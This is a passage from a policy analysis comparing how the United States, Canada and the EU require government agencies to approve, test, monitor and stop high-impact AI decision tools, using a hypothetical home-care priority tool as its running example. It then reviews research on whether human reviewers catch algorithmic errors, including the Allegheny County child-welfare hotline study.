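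Each agency must also have a Chief AI Officer, who sets up the process for independent review and tracks high-impact uses. In large agencies the officer must be a senior executive, but smaller agencies may appoint someone at a lower grade. The officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, which can conflict with these oversight duties. An officer whose success depends partly on how much AI the agency adopts may be reluctant to slow a popular project. Large agencies must also have an AI governance board, with members from offices such as legal, privacy and civil rights, but the memorandum does not require the board to approve individual systems.

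### Deciding that a use is not high-impact

The reviewer and the signature are compulsory only for high-impact AI, so a great deal depends on how an agency classifies its tool. The list of presumed high-impact uses from the Executive Office of the President includes:

- **Physical safety:** critical infrastructure, emergency services, traffic control, vehicles and robots that could seriously injure someone, and work with hazardous chemicals.
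- **Health care:** diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance.
- **Policing and justice:** identifying suspects, forecasting crime, and decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.
- **Immigration:** risk assessments of people who want to enter or stay in the country.
- **Public services:** applications for benefits, loans and public housing, and the detection of fraud.
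- **Federal employment:** hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal.

The list also covers limits on protected speech, biometric identification of people in public places, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision.

An official who determines in writing that a listed use does not meet the definition must notify the Chief AI Officer, who does not have to approve the determination but may reverse it at any time. The agency must publish a summary of each determination with its justification. It must also provide the determination itself if asked by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the President.

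Some of these determinations will be right. A benefits agency might use AI to turn handwritten applications into text, which a caseworker then checks against the original. The tool's output is hardly a principal basis for the benefits decision. It is much harder to argue this about a tool that ranks the applications, even if a caseworker signs each result.

The federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies classified 445 of them, about 12 per cent, as high-impact. Another 110 were presumed high-impact, but agencies judged that they were not. If all 445 were also presumed high-impact, agencies overrode the presumption for 110 of 555 uses, or about one in five. If some were not, the proportion was higher.

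That proportion is large enough to deserve scrutiny, but it does not show that agencies abused the exception. To establish abuse, someone would have to read the justifications and find out how officials actually use the tools. The figure also leaves out any listed use that an agency wrongly treated as ordinary without writing a determination.

Two agencies could reach different answers about the same hiring software. Suppose both buy a tool that ranks job applications. One says the ranking is a principal basis for deciding whom to interview, because its managers rarely read beyond the first 30 names. The other says its managers read every application, so the ranking is only a convenience. Both could be right, or the second agency might be describing what its managers are supposed to do rather than what they actually do. A central office can reduce such differences by giving every agency the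 same guidance. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, issued a memo on hiring tools in August 2026.

### Pilots and waivers

An American agency can also put a high-impact tool into limited use before meeting all the requirements. M-25-21 exempts a pilot if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified it. People must be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency must still follow the usual practices where it can.

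Pilots let an agency learn from real cases what it would not learn in a laboratory. But the memorandum does not say how large or long a limited pilot may be. A home-care department could try its tool in one region for six months, and thousands of people might wait longer for care because of a score that nobody had properly tested. An applicant who needs help getting out of bed may also be in no position to weigh whether to opt out.

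Canada has no such exemption for pilots that affect real people, which seems the better rule for benefits and care. A department can still test a tool by hiding its scores from caseworkers and comparing those scores with the caseworkers' decisions. It would learn much of what it needs to know without risk to applicants.

An agency that wants to keep using a system without a required safeguard needs a waiver. In the United States, an agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement for a particular system after a written risk assessment. The officer must find that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first reason might apply if testing a tool for longer would leave people without an emergency service. The second is broader, and an agency with too few staff might try to use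 it whenever a safeguard was slow.

Because of this, the memorandum controls waivers much more tightly than ordinary risk acceptance. The Chief AI Officer cannot delegate the power to grant waivers, must report each one to OMB within 30 days, and must recertify it every year. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, or state that they have no waivers. But the memorandum does not require anyone to publish a government-wide total, so an outsider who wants to know how often agencies waive safeguards has to check each agency's notices.

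In Canada, an exception needs approval from outside the department. According to the Government of Canada, the assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must first approve the request, which then goes to a central review board. The board has no programme to launch and sees requests from many departments, so it can more easily notice when a department requests an exception because of a routine inconvenience.

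### Facial recognition and approval for each use

A department can reasonably approve a home-care tool once, because the tool does much the same job for every applicant. Approving police facial recognition software does not settle whether each use of it is justified, because officers can use the same cameras and software to look for a missing child one day and to scan the crowd at a protest the next.

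The leading British case is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The force began trying out live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist of several hundred people. If the software found a possible match, an officer checked it before anyone intervened. Otherwise the system deleted the passer-by's biometric data almost at once. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the use of the system on a shopping street in Cardiff in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018.

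The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, mainly because the law and the force's policies left individual officers too much choice. Officers could put someone on a watchlist if that person was wanted on a warrant or suspected of a crime, but also if the police wanted intelligence about them, which could cover almost anyone. The policies also gave no proper criteria for where to use the cameras. The European Convention on Human Rights requires an interference with privacy to be "in accordance with the law", and rules this loose did not meet that standard.

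The force also lost on its data protection assessment, and on its duty to consider equality because it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The Court accepted that the effect on Mr Bridges himself had been proportionate. It did not ban the technology, and the force could continue to use it if it had clearer rules.

Requiring a more senior officer to approve each deployment would not have solved the problem on its own, because without criteria for whom to look for and where, a chief superintendent's choices could be as arbitrary as a sergeant's. The ruling concerned the right to privacy and a technology that scans large numbers of people who are not under suspicion, so it does not automatically apply to a home-care score. Even so, any agency that relies on senior approval should tell its approvers what to check.

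The EU's AI Act sets such criteria itself and usually requires someone other than the police to apply them. Article 5, in force since February 2025, generally bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places. If national law permits, they may use it only to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes.

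Each use needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, who must be satisfied on objective evidence that the use is necessary and proportionate. The police must limit when and where they use the system and whom they seek. In an urgent case, they can start without authorisation but must ask for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

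Article 26(10) deals with searches of recorded material, for example when police look for a suspect in last week's footage from a railway station. It is one of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which start to apply later than the bans. The deployer (the organisation using the system under its own authority) must request authorisation in advance or within 48 hours. The approver can be a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. Unlike Article 5, this provision does not expressly require the administrative authority to be independent.

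Police need no authorisation, however, when they use the system for the initial identification of a possible suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. If a camera records a man breaking a shop window, they can use the system to identify him without asking a judge, but they need authorisation if they already know who he is and want to search station footage for him. The exception avoids thousands of routine applications, but its scope depends largely on how strictly the police interpret "initial" and "directly linked".

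Approval for each use would make little sense for the home-care tool, because a judge would have to authorise every application. Case-by-case approval suits powers that officials use selectively, where the choice of target is the main danger. A welfare agency that uses software to pick out people for fraud investigations is perhaps an intermediate case. The agency could approve the software once but require separate approval whenever investigators want to search a new group, such as everyone at one address.

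### Senior approval or approval close to the work?

A senior approver is freer than a programme manager to stop a project. Suppose the manager of the home-care programme has promised that the new tool will save $5 million. If she also decides whether to accept its risks, she has a strong reason to consider them tolerable. The deputy head oversees other programmes and can cancel this project without ending her career. The deputy head can also see effects outside the programme, such as people ending up in hospital because they waited too long for home care.

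However, senior officials can be under the same pressure. According to the petition against Australia's aged-care algorithm, the system went live three days after the department warned the minister about the limits on overrides. Contracts, training and public announcements make a launch hard to delay, so an approver who first hears of a problem in the final week has little real choice, whatever her rank.

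Senior approvers also know less about the work. A deputy head may have 20 minutes for a briefing written by a project team, and will probably not ask why the tool counts a fall in the past year but not one 13 months ago. An experienced manager in a local office might notice this immediately. The American approach uses this knowledge, as long as the official is properly trained and has enough authority to refuse, because a junior manager who can only say yes is not really accepting a risk.

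A four-month wait for approval will also harm some people if the tool would have found urgent cases sooner. But governments can reduce delay without lowering the approver's rank. M-25-21 encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, and the EU's 24-hour rule lets police act first in an emergency. Governments could also give a deputy head a deadline for replying.

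The biggest problem with senior approval is probably that it gives teams a reason to keep their systems below the threshold that triggers it, especially when approval is slow and demanding. A Canadian programme that scores 52 per cent needs to lower its score by only a few points to avoid needing the deputy head's approval. An American programme gains even more if it can argue that its tool is not high-impact, because it then avoids the compulsory impact assessment, the independent review and the signature. If agencies raise the approver's rank without checking classifications, senior officials could therefore see fewer risky systems.

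If Canadian programmes were adjusting their answers to keep scores below 51 or 76 per cent, we would expect unusually many scores just under those thresholds. With only 32 published assessments, such a pattern would be hard to distinguish from chance. The Canadian and American figures count systems and classifications rather than refusals, so we cannot tell from them whether senior approvers stop more bad tools than junior ones do.

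Who checks the classification seems to matter more than whether an assistant deputy minister or a deputy head gives final approval. Somebody outside the programme should review every score within a few points of a boundary, every determination that a listed use is not high-impact, and a random sample of the rest. With that check in place, an agency could leave most approvals to officials who understand the work and have the power to refuse. It could reserve its most senior people for waivers and for any system whose results officials must follow, since caseworkers cannot correct the system's mistakes.

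## What conditions must an agency meet before and during use?

An official's approval is a weak safeguard unless the agency has tested the tool, trained its staff and planned for mistakes. In the United States, the Executive Office of the President's memorandum M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put them in place, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply unless they have a waiver. Canada's directive on automated decision-making imposes more conditions as a system's impact level rises. The EU's AI Act puts duties on public bodies that use high-risk systems, but they do not apply yet.

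Here is roughly what each would ask of the home-care department if its priority tool used machine learning.

| Condition | United States | Canada, Level III | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect real-world results | Tests for bias in the data and model | Mainly the supplier's duty |
| Impact assessment | Written, with a review inside the agency | Published, with an expert review | Written, and sent to a regulator |
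| Staff | Regular training on the particular system | Documentation and training courses | Competence, training, authority and support |
| Notice | None among the seven practices | A notice and a public description of the system | Applicants must know the system is in use |
| Challenge | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" | Reasons for each refusal, and existing routes of appeal | Complaint arrangements set out in the assessment |
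| Monitoring | Continued testing and periodic human review | Scheduled checks of outcomes | Checks based on the supplier's instructions |
| Stopping | Stop if the practices are not in place | No express rule | Suspend if the system may present a risk |

The Canadian column follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text. The Government of Canada says its June 2025 improvements included stronger testing and monitoring, so the current duties are probably somewhat stricter.

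### When the European duties begin

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the law postponing them came into force six days before that date. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, which would probably include a tool that helps decide who receives public care. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

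Public authorities have longer to comply for systems they already use. If a system is in service before 2 December 2027, the supplier and the public body have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly, in which case the duties apply earlier. A department that launched its tool in November 2027 would have nearly three years, while one that launched a brand-new tool in January 2028 would have to comply from the first day. The deadline depends on when the supplier first sold that type and model, so a department could apparently buy an old, unchanged model in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

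This gives departments a reason to avoid updating old tools. If the supplier offers a redesign that deals better with fast-moving illnesses, accepting it could make all the duties apply sooner, so a cautious manager might keep the worse version. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions apply in the meantime, but they do not require the department to test the tool as the AI Act's rules would.

### Testing a tool without seeing its code

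An American agency must test the home-care tool even if the supplier offers it as an online service and will not reveal its code or training data. M-25-21 suggests querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the supplier test data and obtaining the results.

To use the first method, the department could take 1,000 closed files, remove the names, and ask experienced nurses to rate how urgent each one is without seeing any scores. It would then run the files through the tool and compare its scores with the nurses' ratings. Next, it could change one detail at a time. If moving a fall from 12 to 13 months ago lowers the score by 30 points, the department has found a cutoff that the vendor's sales material probably doesn't mention. It should also invent some files to test rare conditions, because 1,000 real ones might include only one or two people with motor neurone disease.

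Giving the files to the supplier takes less work but produces weaker evidence, because the supplier runs the test and wants a good result. The supplier could also train the tool on the test files, and the tool would then do well on them without being any better at assessing new applicants. M-25-21 recommends checking for this in AI contracts, and the simplest precaution is to withhold some files from the supplier.

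In Canada, a department that uses proprietary software must secure by contract every released version and the right to test the software, or have outsiders audit it, when an investigation or court case requires this. If an applicant challenges a refusal, the department can rerun her file on the version it used at the time. It could not do this by querying a live service that the supplier had since updated.

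To test whether the tool gives lower scores to an ethnic minority, the department needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but European data protection law restricts the use of such data. The EU's 2026 amendments let public bodies use it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as tight access controls and deletion afterwards, but do not require anyone to carry out the test.

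### Writing the impact assessment

An American impact assessment must state the tool's expected benefit over the agency's existing process, supported by figures or qualitative analysis. If the department's nurses already pick out 90 per cent of urgent cases within a week, a tool that picks out 85 per cent needs some other justification, such as lower cost. The assessment must also cover costs and set a schedule for reassessment.

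The EU's version, a fundamental-rights impact assessment, concentrates on the people affected. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists six things that a public body must describe before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system:

- how the system fits into its work
- how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- what specific harm they might suffer
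- how people will oversee the system
- what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

For the home-care tool, a useful answer to the fourth item would be "people whose illness progresses quickly may wait too long". "Risk of inaccurate outputs" would be too vague for anyone to tell which cases to check.

In similar cases, the department may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the supplier. That saves work, but the supplier does not know that low-scoring applicants in this department wait three months, or that half of them live alone. The 2026 amendments also let a department refer to its data protection assessment, or copy in the relevant parts, to avoid answering the same questions twice. This seems sensible if someone still considers harms unrelated to data, such as a fall while waiting for care.

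Canada, Europe and the United States differ in who can read the results of an impact assessment. Canadian departments publish theirs. European agencies will have to send theirs to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products, but will not need its approval. American agencies must document the assessment, but M-25-21 does not require them to publish it. The Department of Labor keeps its impact assessment form in a "secure repository", according to the government technology news site FedScoop.

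For Canada's separate expert review, a department must consult at least one expert for systems at Levels II and III, according to the Government of Canada's (2025) guide to peer review. Under the 2023 text, Level IV requires two experts, and a department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Training and authority for caseworkers

Canada's requirements increase by level, most clearly for training. The 2023 text requires no training at Level I. Level II requires documentation on how the system is designed and works, and Level III adds training courses. At Level IV, staff must repeat the courses, and the department must have a way to verify completion. From Level III up, a human must make the final decision, and the process must also include specific points at which people intervene.

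A caseworker could complete a course and still have no practical way to disagree with a score. The EU's rules deal with this better. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". *Article 14*, also published by the Commission, requires the supplier to provide the system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

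In the home-care department, competence would mean knowing that the score predicts hospital admission rather than need for help at home. Authority would mean that a caseworker could depart from a score without asking her manager or missing a performance target. "Support" presumably includes enough time, so a department that gave her one minute per file would struggle to show that it had complied. The law largely assumes that a well-trained caseworker with enough time would notice the tool's mistakes, but meeting these conditions does not establish that she would.

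These duties would also make it hard for a European agency to ban overrides of a high-risk system, as Australia did for home-care funding. But Article 14's requirement that people be able to override the system applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so an agency might argue that equal treatment makes a ban appropriate.

The 2026 amendments weakened the more general duty on organisations that use AI to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. These organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stricter duty in Article 26 is unchanged and will still cover those who oversee high-risk systems.

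### Telling applicants and letting them object

Applicants can ask whether a score was wrong only if they know about it. Canada's 2023 text requires no notice at Level I, a plain-language notice at Level II, and both a notice and a published description of the system from Level III. At Level I, the department need only publish a general explanation of common results, but at Level III it must also explain each refusal to the applicant. Article 26 of the AI Act will require public bodies to inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them, but it does not specify what else the notice should contain.

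None of the seven American practices requires an agency to tell applicants about the AI. This undermines two of them. One gives people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The other gives users and the public a way to send feedback, which the agency must take into account. An applicant who thinks a caseworker alone judged her needs to be low will probably appeal on the wrong grounds, if she appeals at all.

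The agency may adapt its existing appeals process, since a second process would confuse people. But many processes allow appeals only against refusals, so an applicant placed at the back of the queue because of his score has nothing to appeal against while he waits. The agency should therefore also let people ask for a review of their priority. The reviewer should read the file before looking at the score, or she may repeat the original mistake.

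### Monitoring the tool and reassessing it after changes

A tool may become unreliable after it passes its tests, even if nobody changes it. For example, if the local hospital starts recording falls under a code the tool doesn't recognise, everyone who has recently fallen will get a lower score. M-25-21 requires monitoring that can detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or its context. Canadian departments must check outcomes on a schedule for unintended results and for compliance with their legislation. They must also publish information on how effective and efficient the system is.

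Under Article 26, European bodies must follow the supplier's instructions on monitoring. They must also keep any system-generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, which must be at least six months. Six months would be too short for home care, because an applicant might wait three months, be refused and spend another four months on an internal appeal before asking a court why her score was so low.

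All three sets of rules require a review of the assessment after certain changes. The American definition of "significant modification" covers changes to the software and changes to where and why an agency uses a tool. The department would have to reassess its tool if the supplier retrained the model, or if managers began using the unchanged scores to decide how many hours of care people receive. A new use like this is easy to miss because no technical team is involved.

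Canadian departments must review the assessment on a schedule and update it when a system's functions or scope change. The directive covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older systems can be exempt. According to the Government of Canada's guide, a department that significantly modifies a newer system must complete a new assessment, which may show that the system needs further safeguards. In Europe, a public body will have to update its assessment whenever it considers one of the six elements out of date.

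### When should the department stop using the tool?

None of these rules gives an error rate at which an agency must stop. M-25-21 requires a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but each agency has to decide what level is appropriate. It should set that level before launch, while the old procedure is still running and stopping would be easy.

Suppose the department puts everyone who scores below 40 in a slow queue. Each month, a nurse who cannot see the scores reads 200 of their files, chosen at random, and counts an error for each applicant who needs care urgently. The department decides to stop using the scores if she finds more than 10 errors (5 per cent).

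The department should work out how often a sample would mislead it. If the true error rate is 3 per cent, the nurse will find 11 or more errors in about 4 per cent of months, which means a false alarm roughly every two years. If the true rate is 8 per cent, the count will exceed the limit in about 93 per cent of months. With a sample of only 50 files and the same 5 per cent limit, a tool with a true rate of 3 per cent would set off a false alarm almost one month in five, and managers would soon ignore the alarms.

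The right limit also depends on what would replace the tool. If caseworkers missed 9 per cent of urgent cases before the department bought it, stopping use of the tool when it misses 5 per cent could leave applicants worse off. In that case, the department needs a better fallback, such as having a nurse read every file in the slow queue, or a higher limit until it has one.

In March, the nurse finds 14 errors, or 7 per cent. A manager already appointed for this purpose turns off the scores the same day, and caseworkers go back to sorting applications themselves. The 14 people can receive care at once. But if the tool has put another 1,000 people in the slow queue since the last satisfactory sample, the same error rate would mean that about 70 of them also need care urgently, and nobody knows which ones. One nurse reading 200 files a month would take five months to find them, so the plan has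 to include a source of more nurses.

A European department would have further duties once Article 26 applies. If it has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the tool and inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay, with no need to prove that anyone has been harmed. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the supplier immediately, and then the regulator.

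An American department would keep the tool switched off until it had corrected the problem, and would have to stop using it permanently if proper mitigation was impossible. Canada's 2023 text has no express rule on when to stop using a system, but at Level III it requires recovery and continuity plans for when the system is unavailable.

Before restarting, the department should find the cause, test the corrected tool on files it has not used before, update the impact assessment and ask the responsible official to sign again. When she first signed, she accepted the risks of a tool that seemed to make fewer mistakes.

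### Phrases that leave the agency to decide

Many of the conditions contain an escape clause. M-25-21 requires human review of a system's performance "where feasible", a fail-safe "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices", and appeals "when appropriate". An agency that never set up an appeals process could say that it did not consider one appropriate.

Some of this vagueness is unavoidable because the same seven practices cover a tool that reads breast scans and one that removes personal details from documents. An appeals process makes little sense for the second. Vague rules can also slow down agencies that want to comply. Ashley Casovan, who worked on Canada's directive, testified that people putting it into practice looked for "the bar that they'd need to meet", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, but nobody had developed one. Each agency could partly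 solve this by writing down in the impact assessment what the phrases mean for its particular tool. The home-care department might state that a review is appropriate whenever someone has to wait more than 30 days. An outsider could then check whether it carried out those reviews.

Self-assessment is a bigger weakness, because an agency that decides its tool is not high-impact can skip all seven practices. The federal personnel office's August 2026 memo on hiring tools could make such decisions more common. The office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants or supports quality control before a job offer is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

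Enforcement mostly depends on other parts of the government that wants to use the systems. In the United States, OMB can ask agencies to show that they have complied, and in Canada, the Treasury Board can impose consequences. The EU's regulators should be more independent, and they will have to share their documentation with equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights. Some countries have been slow to set up these regulators, which was one reason for the postponement. The Act leaves each country to decide how far its regulators can fine public bodies.

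### What compliance looked like in 2025 and 2026

The American deadline of 3 April 2026 offers the best evidence so far of whether agencies meet such conditions. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and examined their inventories of AI uses.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all the compliance fields for its 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review breast exams and colonoscopies. It had retired another four or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or dropped every use that did not meet the standards. At both agencies, the deadline seems to have prompted decisions about which tools to keep.

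Elsewhere, the inventories did not always match what officials said. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring plans as in progress. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.

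Some agencies instead reclassified high-impact uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These changes may well have been correct, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But they also removed the need to comply, and the agencies made them around the time of the deadline.

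The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither answered the reporters nor posted an updated inventory. Homeland Security was using a high-impact app that lets agents photograph someone and check the person's identity against a database. The department had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had a year's notice of the deadline.

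The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Small Business Administration was years late in publishing its AI inventory, FedScoop reports. The agency had used machine learning since at least 2021, when it introduced a tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. Another GAO report found that, as of January 2026, OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of the ten privacy challenges that experts had identified, so an agency could follow the guidance and still leave important privacy risks unaddressed.

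Agencies supply the answers in the inventories themselves, and a completed field does not show that a test was sound. No published study has yet taken a sample of these tools, repeated the tests and checked whether people can really appeal. Canada's published assessments have the same limitation, and in Europe there is nothing to audit until the duties begin.

### Do the conditions slow down useful tools?

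Officials who want fewer conditions can point to the delays and work that conditions can cause. If the home-care tool finds urgent cases sooner than caseworkers do, every month of testing leaves some people waiting for care they would otherwise have received. The Small Business Administration told GAO that, as of March 2025, all 21 uses on its 2024 list had been paused, discontinued or never deployed, and it had paused some to check whether they complied with new executive orders. European lawmakers postponed their rules partly because the burden of complying was "heavier than expected". They blamed this on late technical standards and late regulators, though, so it is unclear how heavy the burden would have been if the preparations had been on time.

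Similar conditions, issued by the previous administration in March 2024, did not stop American agencies from adopting AI. Agencies reported more than twice as many uses in 2024 as in 2023, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The figures cannot show whether adoption would have been faster without the conditions, and some of the increase may come from better reporting. Most federal uses are also not high-impact, so the strictest conditions never applied to them. Veterans Affairs is perhaps a better example, because it kept 90 high-impact uses running and still reported on every practice.

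The conditions also differ greatly in how much work they require. Telling applicants about the score takes a paragraph in a letter. Having nurses rate 1,000 files might take weeks, but a second department could reuse much of that work, as M-25-21 encourages, and test only what is different about its own applicants. A government worried about delay could pay for shared test files and publish examples of acceptable assessments. That would help more than exempting tools from testing, because an agency that skips the tests does not know whether its tool is useful.

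## Does review by an official catch the system's errors?

Even a well-tested tool makes mistakes. An official's judgement is often the last check before a decision reaches someone, unless the government bans overrides, as Australia did for home-care funding. An agency may accept a tool's known weaknesses because an official reviews its output. Researchers have tested how well officials catch mistakes, both in experiments and in offices where staff used real systems.

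### Green's review of 41 policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers on how people should oversee government algorithms. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment a system produces a result, such as a judge deciding whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Ten of the documents concern American risk tools that Green chose for being controversial, so the counts do not represent rules worldwide.

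He concluded that none of the three approaches gives reliable protection. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most high-stakes systems, because a person already signs the result. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, but he found that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Meaningful review requires officials to understand the system and weigh everything else in the file. Most studies suggested that they struggle to do this, even with explanations and training.

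Green also argues that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency can promote a tool as better than its staff and then, when critics point to its mistakes, reply that the staff will correct them. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the precision of an algorithm used in deciding what help jobseekers get, but also described it as only a "second opinion". When something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

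Green argues that an agency that does not trust a tool without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. His point about blame would hold even if reviewers were good at their job, because the people who chose the tool could still blame the reviewers. But the claim that review gives a false sense of security depends on how many errors reviewers miss.

### Following the tool too much, too little or selectively

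Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A caseworker makes an error of omission if she overlooks a man's rapidly progressing illness because the home-care tool didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission if she refuses care because the tool lists a daughter at home, although a letter in the file shows that the daughter has moved out. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and ignore a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes.

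Police officers reviewing facial recognition matches have trusted them too much. Green cites research on a live system in London, where officers judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, even though their job was to check the matches and they were free to reject them.

Other experiments have found less automation bias. In a series of Dutch studies, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Neither the first study, with 605 participants, nor the second, with 904, found that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. This is only partly reassuring, because people may defer too much to experts as well.

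The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern, called selective adherence, did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They ran this last study soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a discriminatory risk model. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case their alertness might fade over time.

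Officials can also follow advice selectively when no ethnic stereotype is involved. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system in *'Just like I thought'*. The officers trusted and followed the advice that matched their own intuition, and explanations of the advice did not change their trust. An officer with a mistaken hunch may therefore reject a good recommendation as readily as an experienced officer might reject a bad one.

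### Can reviewers correct a discriminatory tool?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with people who make such choices for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added numbers for five minutes and decided how much money to return to someone who had lent it to them. The researchers trained machine-learning models to predict how well an applicant would do.

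The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. One group of 460 decided without help. Another 474 received grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received grades from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. They told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

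Even when the tool graded one applicant clearly above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without a tool, they tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they discriminated against women. The fair model did not remove their nationality bias, because they also overrode the model to suit their own preferences.

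Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either model. They therefore lost money by rejecting advice, yet they followed it in the cases where rejecting it would have prevented discrimination.

The participants were not public officials, and the experiment rewarded them for picking good performers rather than for treating people equally. An official with a legal duty not to discriminate might resist more. But the 13 professionals interviewed afterward saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A caseworker whose managers care most about clearing the queue may well feel the same.

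### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that uses public records about the family to score each report from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

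The county later discovered that a technical fault had given the model some wrong information, often by returning zeros in place of a family's real history. Most of the resulting scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to study how staff reacted to wrong scores. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, and recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed.

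The tool influenced the staff. They investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have received the mandatory label with correct data before the launch, and 71 per cent afterwards. Yet they often departed from a wrong score without knowing about the fault. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and only about 30 per cent of the others.

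They also seem to have picked the right families. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the underestimated group, compared with 15 per cent of the other families with similar displayed scores.

Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports with the mandatory label and 57 per cent of those given the label by mistake. The lower rate shows that staff noticed something wrong in some of the mislabelled reports, but they still investigated most of them. Some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons, since the corrected score is itself only a prediction. At lower displayed scores, staff treated reports with overestimated scores much like those with correct ones.

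De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the work helped staff catch the model's errors. Staff heard the call and could open the public records the model used, so they could still read a family history that the model had counted as zero. They also had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not test these explanations separately, and they wondered whether staff hired after the launch would do as well.

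Under these conditions, officials can catch some mistakes more easily than others. A caseworker in the home-care department could correct a wrong address match if she could see the applicant's file. She would find it much harder to notice that the tool gives too little weight to a rare illness, because every fact on her screen would be right.

### Why Polish caseworkers left the category alone

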